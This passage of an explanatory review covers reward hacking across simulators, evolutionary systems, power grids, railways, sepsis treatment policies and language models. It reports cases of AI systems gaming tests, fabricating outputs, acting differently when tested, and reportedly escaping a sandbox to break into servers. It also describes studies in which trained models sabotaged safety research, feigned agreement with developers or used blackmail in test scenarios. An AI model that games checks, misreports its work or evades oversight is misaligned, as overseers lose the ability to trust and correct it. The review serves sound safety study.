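Pan and colleagues call sudden drops in the true reward *phase transitions*, by analogy with water turning to ice. At some threshold of capability, the policy switches to a different kind of behaviour, and the proxy reward rises sharply as the true reward falls. A developer who tested only networks below the threshold and extended the trend would have predicted that a larger network was safe.

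The merging task suggests why the change can be abrupt. The proxy reward is high when a car merges skilfully or doesn't merge at all. A car that brakes on the ramp but still merges probably slows the highway more than one that merges well, so this partial step towards the exploit would lower the reward. Measuring how skilfully small networks merge therefore reveals little about whether a larger one will stop instead of merging.

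Developers of a real system would have even less information, since they would mainly see the proxy reward improving. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one.

### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment shows that plausible-looking rewards can fail in this way, and that greater capability can trigger the failure. The five-out-of-nine figure does not estimate how often an engineer's reward will fail, because all of these results come from simulators and the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed. The paper's definition of "phase transition" has no numerical threshold, so deciding when a steep decline counts as a sudden one is partly a matter of judgement.

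Some of the failures also depend on whose goals count as the true reward. Pan and colleagues justified the insulin task by pointing to patients who cannot afford the safest treatment and would choose the cheapest. Later benchmarks reverse the two rewards. In both Laidlaw and colleagues' version and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money on insulin. By that standard, the larger networks of 2022, which spent more and lowered the patient's risk, were probably doing the right thing. A public health official might likewise prefer the early lockdown. The blocked ramp is the least disputable case, since hardly anyone would want to be stuck on it.

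### Later tests in the same simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five settings, including the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks. In traffic, the true reward fell from about −2,280 under human-like driving to −57,380 after unrestricted training on the proxy. In the reversed insulin task, it fell from −72,600 to −599,000. These results show that the proxies can be hacked severely, but not that hacking is likely, because the team tuned the training settings to make sure it would occur.

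Their data also provide a separate check on the sudden drops. They trained some policies with a penalty for departing from the base policy, then repeated the training with progressively weaker penalties. Weakening the penalty, like enlarging the network, gives training more room to search. In traffic, halving one penalty took the median true reward from −1,350 to −54,350. The five training runs already varied enormously at the stronger setting, which suggests that some had collapsed while others were still fine. The epidemic task also had a sharp drop, but in the insulin task the true reward declined in steps, from −47,500 to −164,000, as the penalty shrank to a twentieth of its initial strength. Most of the other types of penalty they tried showed the same contrast between traffic and insulin. This matches the 2022 results, in which the only harmful proxy without a sudden change was in the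 insulin task, although the rewards had since been swapped.

Longer training can still worsen performance after someone has corrected the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that adjusts a proxy reward using preferences between pairs of episodes. Training for longer on the adjusted reward gave equal or better results in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

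### Evidence from language models

Most recent work on capability and reward hacking uses language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that hacking gets worse as models grow, because stronger optimisation pushes them towards unusual outputs for which the proxy had little data. The experimental evidence for this claim is mixed.

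Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden one for the intended behaviour. Training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two, and using larger models did not close it. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, but they stopped exploring before they found the safe one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking appeared only above a certain model size in its test environment, an abrupt change resembling a phase transition. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which choosing the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates first lowered the true reward or left it flat, then suddenly raised it.

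Other experiments, by contrast, found less reward hacking in stronger models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none did as well on them as on the visible ones, and letting the agents search for longer did not reliably narrow the gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, but even with an improved reward the largest had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

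The findings probably disagree because capability helps a model with the real task as well as with the exploit. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors and attributes hacking to tasks that are too hard for the model. A small model that could not write working code often copied the reference solution, probably because only copies earned any reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner two small models went back to hacking.

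*ImpossibleBench* (2025) sets coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated 54 per cent of the time on one set of tasks. Extra capability therefore seems most dangerous where the intended behaviour is impossible or earns less than the exploit. On the blocked ramp, for example, even a skilful merge scores lower than stopping. For a grid policy, the intended behaviour could be impossible in a scenario where no permitted switching action clears an overload.

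### Setting a limit and predicting the onset

When the reward itself is learned from human judgements, the true reward typically rises with optimisation, levels off and may then fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They measure optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the trained policy's choices have moved from those of the starting policy. With M comparisons between pairs of answers, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

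√min(log M, K).

The formula treats training as picking the best of many random options. The expected quality of the best option grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M options. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons provide no more information about the true reward to guide further optimisation. The formula also implies that the gain grows slowly with feedback, so doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support would take about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a large model stood in for the human judges. It sets an upper limit on the gain but does not predict how far the true reward will fall if training continues.

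In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) qualify the finding that weaker policies give little warning. They recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. How often a model hacked before training did not determine when onset occurred. Some models that rarely hacked at first reached onset sooner than models that hacked more.

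A simulation fitted to step-by-step records of a small model's behaviour in ten runs predicted the median onset of the exploit in a model about seven times larger with an error of 11.3 per cent. An estimate from five actual runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5 per cent. A developer could therefore get a useful forecast by tracking how small models' behaviour changes during training. The method needs a detector that recognises the exploit in the small runs, so it cannot forecast an exploit that appears only in the larger model.

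## Recorded examples of reward hacking

Researchers deliberately introduced many of the reward flaws in these experiments. Policies have also exploited rewards that engineers tried to write well. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of such cases since April 2018. Krakovna began by merging several older lists into a spreadsheet of 30 examples. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits and edits the description.

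The list uses the term *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. They counted around 60 examples. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet that an outside user saved in April 2024, has 74 lines, but at least one is only an invitation to submit examples, so the copy holds at most 73.

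Specification gaming also occurs in evolutionary algorithms, which mutate a population of candidate designs and keep those that score highest on a fitness function, the equivalent of a reward. Lehman and colleagues gathered stories from this field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which they describe as the first published collection of such stories. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that would walk or crawl to a target. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that reached the target by falling over. Sims then made taller creatures start farther away.

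### A bonus that can be collected again

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced and included the game in an internal benchmark. The policy found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the policy scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

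Reward hacking is older than deep learning. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Something similar happened in a 2004 experiment with a physical Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a marked path. The robot could only go forward, left or right, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of these moves. It went back and forth along the first straight stretch and never reached the bends.

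Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards along the way when the final goal is too distant to learn from. Shaping is certain to leave the best policy unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the *potential* Φ gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. Suppose γ = 1 and the cyclist starts 100 metres from the goal, rides to within 60 metres and then returns. The ride out earns 40 points and the ride back costs 40, so a lap earns nothing. The 1998 reward paid for the ride out and took nothing back, so every lap was profitable. When γ is below 1, the potentials of all the states along the way still cancel in the discounted sum, which leaves only the start and the end. A potential for the boat could measure distance along the course, and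 circling in the lagoon would then earn nothing.

### Flaws in the simulator

A policy can also exploit bugs in its simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Some developers train a neural network to imitate an environment and then train the policy inside the imitation. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an online discussion of the list, quotes a case in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The policy found movements that stopped the imitation monsters from firing at all in some runs and extinguished fireballs that had begun to form. The imitation misrepresented how the monsters respond to those movements, so the policy had learned a way to survive that depended on the imitation's errors. This is an example of the simulator-induced reversals discussed earlier.

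Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to real-world systems because the underlying fault is a false assumption, and designers make those about real systems too. Their example is a traffic-optimisation task whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. The example is hypothetical, but the concern applies equally to power grids and railways.

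### A measurement that looks right

Rewards depend on measurements, and it may be easier for a policy to change the measurement than the thing measured. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of tiny test worlds for studying failures of this kind. Each world includes a true reward that the policy never receives.

In one of these worlds, the policy has to water tomatoes that keep drying out, and the reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. Stepping onto a square with a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the policy. Policies trained with standard learning methods learned to use the bucket, which earned a high reward while the tomatoes dried out. The researchers put the bucket there deliberately, so the result, like that of Pan and colleagues, does not show how often reward hacking occurs in real designs.

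An accurate sensor can cause the same problem if it measures too little. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking puts that face one block's height above the table, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead, which is much easier and raises the face to the same height. A fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to be in line with the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

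An example closer to today's coding agents comes from GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software. A test compared the repaired program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed.

### An evaluator fooled by appearances

Instead of writing a reward, developers sometimes ask people to judge the policy's behaviour and train a second model to predict their judgements. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used this method to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the judges approved. A second camera would have exposed this, although a policy trained with two cameras might have learned another way to mislead the judges.

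An automatic test can be fooled in a similar way. In an experiment published in 2011, researchers wanted to block mutations that made digital organisms reproduce faster. Their software measured how fast each mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and rejected the fast ones. The organisms evolved not to reproduce in the test environment but to reproduce rapidly outside it. When the researchers removed the cues that distinguished the two environments, the organisms evolved to hold back at random, so some passed the test by luck.

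These organisms had no concept of a test, but their survival depended on its result, and this selection was enough to produce the behaviour. An engineer who keeps retraining a policy until it passes a fixed safety test applies the same kind of selection.

### What a list of examples can establish

The cases cover more than four decades and very different methods. Around 1983, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko program rated its own rules of thumb by their usefulness, and one rule reached the top rating by getting itself credited with what other rules had found. Reward hacking is therefore not limited to neural networks or to one training algorithm, and an engineer who changes methods should still expect it. The variety of loopholes is also a reason not to rely on patches, since the designers did not foresee them, even though each one looks obvious afterwards.

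Readers cannot use this list to estimate how often reward hacking happens, because nobody submits the training runs that went well. Many failures are missing too, since researchers usually fix the bug and leave it out of the published paper, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* points out. Others go unnoticed. A burning boat is easy to notice, but a policy that loses 3 per cent of the true reward by exploiting a loophole just looks slightly imperfect.

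The choice of which cases belong on the list is partly subjective. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the bad ones from the good. At the good end they put Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts. Most of the classic cases come from games and simulators. The Lego robot case shows that reward hacking can occur on a physical machine, but it doesn't show how often it would occur in a control room.

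### Language models and software tests

Studies of language models come closer to measuring how often reward hacking occurs, because researchers can give a model the same task many times and count the attempts that involve it. Much of the evidence comes from programming tasks, where the model is rewarded for code that passes a set of tests.

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by language models into four levels according to what the model exploits. At the lowest level, a model pads its answers or flatters the user because judges tend to reward both. At the second, it invents explanations for answers that happen to be right. At the third, it exploits the blind spots of a particular judge, and at the fourth, it exploits the environment, including tests and logs. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues discussed reward tampering mostly through hypothetical cases, but coding agents now do it in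 experiments.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment in its research-engineering benchmark. One task was to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the resulting model almost unchanged. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found hacking in almost 100 per cent of attempts at this task, but it was the most hackable in the set, so the figure is a worst case and not an average. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted one of METR's tasks and three other scenarios. In those tests, too, o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to.

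Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied eight settings that extended beyond programming. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, it has to summarise a set of articles, one of which is missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article. Every leading model they tested exploited the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

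The same study offers the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. It compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited tasks more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits the large share of coding problems in such training. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, since the first models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to exploit it. Letting a model give up, or explicitly forbidding the exploit, made hacking much rarer but did not end it.

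By late 2026, models differed widely. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects, three times each. Gui had removed the published fixes and cut off the network, so the experiment measured attempts to find an answer, not successes. At least one model made an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks, and the other two were among the easier ones. Nearly every model searched for the existing fix, usually after honest work had stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which triggered the detector on only one task, with a search that Gui considers ordinary engineering.

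Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer was accessible. That is plausible, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models. It also excluded OpenAI's models for technical reasons. Models searching for an answer can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, two OpenAI models running without their usual guardrails escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the solution to one benchmark problem.

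### How a few bad examples spread

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced one way a model can learn reward hacking. Their task comes from a number game. Given 2, 3 and 7 and the target 13, for example, a model should write 2 × 3 + 7. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. The model receives a proxy reward for passing the test, but never the true reward, which is for correctly answering the original problem.

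The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then repeated the experiment but, as is common in practice, first trained the models to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. That model had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as developers usually do, so about 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 examples (fewer than 200) contained cheating.

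After imitating these examples, several models that had previously resisted reward hacking began to cheat during reinforcement learning. The worst reached a hacking rate of 96 per cent. When the researchers removed the bad examples and repeated the training, that model hardly cheated and solved more problems than under any other remedy they tried. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the larger models, never adopted the exploit.

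The cheating also carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, another model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating. The share judged to involve cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent for the model that had cheated most on the number game. That model had altered the test in the number game, but on HumanEval it copied expected answers from the visible tests into its programs. Developers of control policies also use imitation before reinforcement learning. If the decisions a policy imitates include an exploit that scored well, the policy might inherit it, although Khalifa and colleagues tested only language models.

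### Effects beyond the original task

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on models they had trained by reinforcement learning in coding environments with known loopholes. The models learned to cheat on the coding tasks. In unrelated situations, they then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and feigned agreement with their developers' aims.

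In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect with the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and, as Anthropic had done, included hints about how to cheat. They then tested the trained models in invented situations. In one, a company was about to install a system that could detect misaligned behaviour, and the model had information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for a compliance violation. Misaligned behaviour increased as the models learned to cheat, but not in models that never learned to.

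One explanation is that a language model has already learned from its training text that cheating goes with other bad conduct. This would also explain the effect of inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training describe the exploit as acceptable. In both studies, models trained this way still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the environment. A small network that only sets switches on a power grid has no such associations. The risk is more relevant to an advisory system built on a language model, which might learn to cheat on one task and then give operators misleading advice on another.

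Training a model's values in advance has been less successful. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models given "character training" to instil a set of values or rules still learned to hack when reinforcement learning rewarded it. Jose and Stastny tried to change their model's beliefs about hacking by training it, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. It then learned to cheat faster, and its final misalignment scores were higher than those of models that had not seen the documents (0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36), the opposite of what a developer would have expected from its answers about hacking.

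## Failures in power, rail and medical applications

For power grids and railways, the evidence of reward hacking is mainly warnings from designers, who shaped their rewards to avoid failures they had foreseen. More data exist for medicine, where researchers have trained treatment policies on real patients' records and found that some of the policies made alarming recommendations. It is harder to establish whether a faulty reward caused those recommendations.

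### A policy that prefers a blackout

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) describes policies trained to switch connections in a five-substation grid simulated in Grid2Op. Each episode lasts up to a week in five-minute steps, but ends early if the grid collapses or a consumer loses supply. The researchers warn that if most rewards are negative, a policy may learn to crash the grid early, because this ends the episode and stops the negative rewards. They report no run in which this happened.

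As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy loses 1 point per step while the grid is congested, and 100 steps remain. Keeping the grid running returns −100, while an immediate blackout with a penalty of 20 returns −20, so training favours the blackout. A penalty above 100 would remove the incentive in this case, but over a full week of 2,016 steps the penalty would have to exceed 2,016.

Discounting limits the total penalty for carrying on to 1/(1 − γ) points, however long the episode. At γ = 0.99, the penalty over 100 steps is about 63 points, and the blackout still scores better than carrying on. At γ = 0.95, even an endless episode loses only 20 points, which removes the incentive for a blackout. But a reward one hour ahead then counts for only about half as much as an immediate one, which makes the policy short-sighted.

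Another remedy is to add a bonus of 2 points to every step. Surviving the 100 steps then returns +100, while the blackout still returns −20. The bonus changes how policies rank because a policy that keeps the grid running collects it more often, which could not happen in a task of fixed length.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues took this approach. Their reward is 0 for an illegal action and otherwise almost always equals the share of generated power that reaches consumers. If the power stations produce 100 MW and consumers receive 97 MW, the reward is 0.97. Each further step adds to the return, so a blackout loses the reward from the remaining steps. A policy that never acted completed only three of the 20 test scenarios, while the best trained versions completed all 20. The reward evidently works on a small simulated grid, but it was not compared with a negative reward, so the warning remains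 untested.

### How grid designers set the reward

The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) compares the rewards in systems for the same kind of task, many of them built for competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Most combine a reward at each step with a penalty for a blackout, which ranges from nothing to 300 points. A common step reward favours spare capacity. If F is the current on a line and L its limit, the margin is M = max(0, 1 − F/L), and the reward is

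R = Σ [1 − (1 − M)²],

summed over all lines. A line at half its limit earns 0.75, a line at 90 per cent earns 0.19, and a line at or above its limit earns nothing.

This formula gives a slight overload the same score as a severe one. If two lines both carry 101 per cent of their limits, the reward is 0. If a switching action then moves current so that one line carries 152 per cent and the other 50 per cent, the reward rises to 0.75, although the first line is in much greater danger. The survey does not report a policy that exploited this gap, but one 2020 design closes it by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each percentage point by which a line exceeds its limit. The penalty is then 1 for the two slight overloads and 26 for the severe one.

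That design also sets the blackout penalty at 200 points, which is less than the total penalty for eight steps of the severe overload. In principle, correcting one flaw therefore brings back the incentive to cause a blackout. However, Grid2Op's default rules disconnect an overloaded line after a few steps, so the overload would probably not last that long.

A 2024 reward design for power grids adds 4 points whenever the policy does nothing, while line loading can contribute at most 2. If the most heavily loaded line is at 120 per cent and a switching action would bring it down to 80 per cent, doing nothing earns 3.6 points per step. Switching earns 1.2 points in the first step and 5.2 in each later step, so its total reward is higher only from the third step. A bonus meant to prevent needless switching can therefore delay a necessary intervention if the policy plans too few steps ahead.

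Van der Sar and colleagues also tested six rewards on a simulated 14-node grid. For each reward, they trained five policies under normal conditions and five against an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning. The table gives the average share of time steps the grid survived in tests without the opponent.

| Reward | Normal training | Training with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the lines | 87.3% | 57.9% |
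| The same, with +500 for finishing and −300 for a blackout | 89.1% | 44.9% |
| 1 point per step survived | 87.8% | 68.7% |
| Loading of the fullest line, with +500 and −300 | 86.1% | 46.1% |
| Low energy losses | 84.5% | 57.2% |
| Few overloads and disconnected lines | 86.5% | 74.2% |

The survey concludes that the choice of reward has minimal impact. The first column supports this, since counting the steps survived works as well as more elaborate formulas. In the second column, however, survival ranges from 45 to 74 per cent, and the two reward functions that give large rewards at the end of the episode come last. None of the policies completed an episode when tested against the opponent. Most training episodes with the opponent therefore probably ended in the 300-point penalty whatever the policy did, so it would have learned little from them. Longer training might narrow the differences.

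All six rewards are mostly positive while the grid runs normally, so the comparison does not test the blackout warning. Three of the systems in the survey avoid the problem by using no reward. They instead imitate an expert program that tries out actions in simulation.

### Trains that never depart

The Swiss, German and French railways sponsored a 2020 competition in Flatland, the simplified railway world. Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, describe the task as bringing as many trains as possible to their destinations quickly. Each train lost 1 point per step until it arrived, whether it was on the network or still waiting to enter. If all the trains arrived, each received 1 extra point. Trains could not reverse, so two that met head-on blocked each other for the rest of the episode.

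Under these rules, a train that never departs loses as much as one that gets stuck. But the official reward gave policies little guidance during training, so the teams added other rewards and penalties. Laurent and colleagues warn that if the penalties are too harsh, trains could learn never to enter the network. With a large reward for an intermediate goal, trains could learn to collect it repeatedly and never reach their destinations. The researchers present both as possibilities and show no run with either behaviour.

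A large penalty for deadlock can make a train better off never departing. JBR_HSE, the best reinforcement-learning team, gave trains 0.01 points for each cell of progress and 10 for arrival, and deducted 5 for a deadlock. A train 50 cells from its destination would earn 10.5 points for a completed trip. If waiting outside earns 0 and the deadlock penalty applies once, departing is better than waiting whenever the chance of arriving exceeds 5/15.5, or about 32 per cent. With a deadlock penalty of 200, the chance would have to exceed 95 per cent, and many trains on a crowded network would do better to stay out.

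The same reward guards against the second danger because it subtracts the points a train earned for progress when the train moves away from its destination. This would also have stopped the circling bicycle. A fixed bonus for passing a junction would lack this protection. Every piece of track in the competition belonged to a loop, so a train could have collected the bonus repeatedly.

Netcetera, the second-placed reinforcement-learning team, came closest to the behaviour described in the first warning. It called its own solution too cautious because it ran too few trains on large maps. Its largest penalty was for deadlock, but this may not have caused the caution, since all the winning teams also limited the number of trains through explicit rules. JBR_HSE, for example, let a train depart only if a separate model estimated at least a 92 per cent chance of arrival, and relaxed this threshold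 over time. Such a rule also holds trains back, but a dispatcher could inspect and change it.

The official reward also has a weakness, because it penalizes a train that never arrives no more than one that arrives at the time limit. In an example with ten trains and a limit of 500 steps, one train can arrive at step 200 only if the other nine each wait 40 steps. Waiting loses 360 points in total, while abandoning the train loses 300. Even with the 10 extra points for getting every train to its destination, the highest-scoring policy strands the train, whereas a real dispatcher would be unlikely to strand passengers to spare the others a short wait.

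### A treatment policy learned from old records

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. Intensive-care doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. The right doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that recommends doses of both.

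The AI Clinician learned *offline*, from records of what doctors had already done, whereas the insulin policies could try out doses on simulated patients. The researchers took 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston, split as much as 72 hours of each into four-hour steps, and sorted the patients' measurements into 750 typical states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. Using most of these records, they counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. They then calculated the policy with the highest expected return in the resulting model.

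The reward came only at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one. To keep the policy near known practice, the researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the data.

They then evaluated the policy on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals and estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Imperial College London announced the result to the public in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

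### Why giving no drugs scored well

No patient had received treatment on the policy's advice, so the researchers had to estimate its return from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. One common method, importance sampling, gives each patient's history a weight:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × …

Each numerator is the probability that the new policy π would choose the action the doctor took, and each denominator is the probability that doctors choose it. The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' returns, so it depends mostly on patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's choices.

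Few such patients may exist. If a policy recommends a single action at each step and doctors choose that action 60 per cent of the time, independently at each step, only about 13 in 10,000 patients will match the policy for 13 steps in a row, and the rest will get a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues avoided exact zeros by assuming that the policy follows its own recommendation only 99 per cent of the time, but a history with several mismatches still gets very little weight.

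Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a suspicious result in the original paper by Komorowski and colleagues. In most of the 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues attributed this to the weights used in scoring. When a very sick patient dies despite treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have done something different. A policy could therefore improve its score by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases.

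In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers agreed that the no-drug score was misleading, because the method discards everyone who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. Those recommendations show that the policy did not learn to withhold treatment across the board, but they are a weaker defence of its score, because a method that can rank no treatment above intensive care could also be wrong about a less extreme policy.

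A rough calculation gives another reason for doubt. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, translate such values into deaths. If a fraction m of patients die and the record lasts T steps, the value is about

V ≈ 100 × γᵀ × (1 − 2m).

With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17 per cent. The test hospitals recorded 16.4 per cent, so the formula fits the doctors well. The policy's score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate between 1 and 2 per cent. Better doses of two treatments seem very unlikely to prevent about nine in ten deaths.

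Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had reported similar trouble with several evaluation methods on the same Boston database some months before the AI Clinician result appeared. With one method, which relied on a model of the disease, the estimated value of a learned policy was about 70, although a death rate of zero would have given only about 50. With another, the policy seemed to outperform the doctors, but this advantage vanished when the researchers switched to a closely related method.

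*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that is easier to judge without medical knowledge. Other researchers had trained a policy to order blood tests, rewarding it for informative results. For comparison, they evaluated a policy that ordered tests at random 1 per cent of the time. They estimated that this random policy gained more information than the doctors, even though the doctors ordered more tests. Riachi and colleagues suspect that the evaluation used a poor model of how often doctors order tests.

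### When the records mislead

A policy can also learn bad treatment from a correct reward if the records leave out doctors' reasons for their decisions. In an invented example of 200 patients, a drug lowers mortality in both mild and severe cases, but doctors give it mainly to the severely ill.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 died | 8 of 80 died |
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 died | 12 of 20 died |
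| All patients | 33 of 100 died | 20 of 100 died |

Without data on how ill the patients were, a policy will learn only that 33 per cent of treated patients died, compared with 20 per cent of untreated ones, and will withhold a useful drug. Statisticians call this *confounding*, because the severity of the illness affects both the treatment and the outcome. The reward correctly records who survived, so it is not the cause of the error.

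Gottesman and colleagues observed a related failure in their policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, so there was almost no evidence of what happens without it. Many had died, and the learning algorithm treated the rarely tried option as potentially better than one with known poor results. The AI Clinician's limit on rare actions reduces this risk. According to the developers' reply, in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the treatment it recommends. In the other 237, it recommends treatments that clinicians chose less often.

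How researchers summarise the records also affects the treatment policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. The data and the reward had not changed, so much of the advice depended on the arbitrary starting point.

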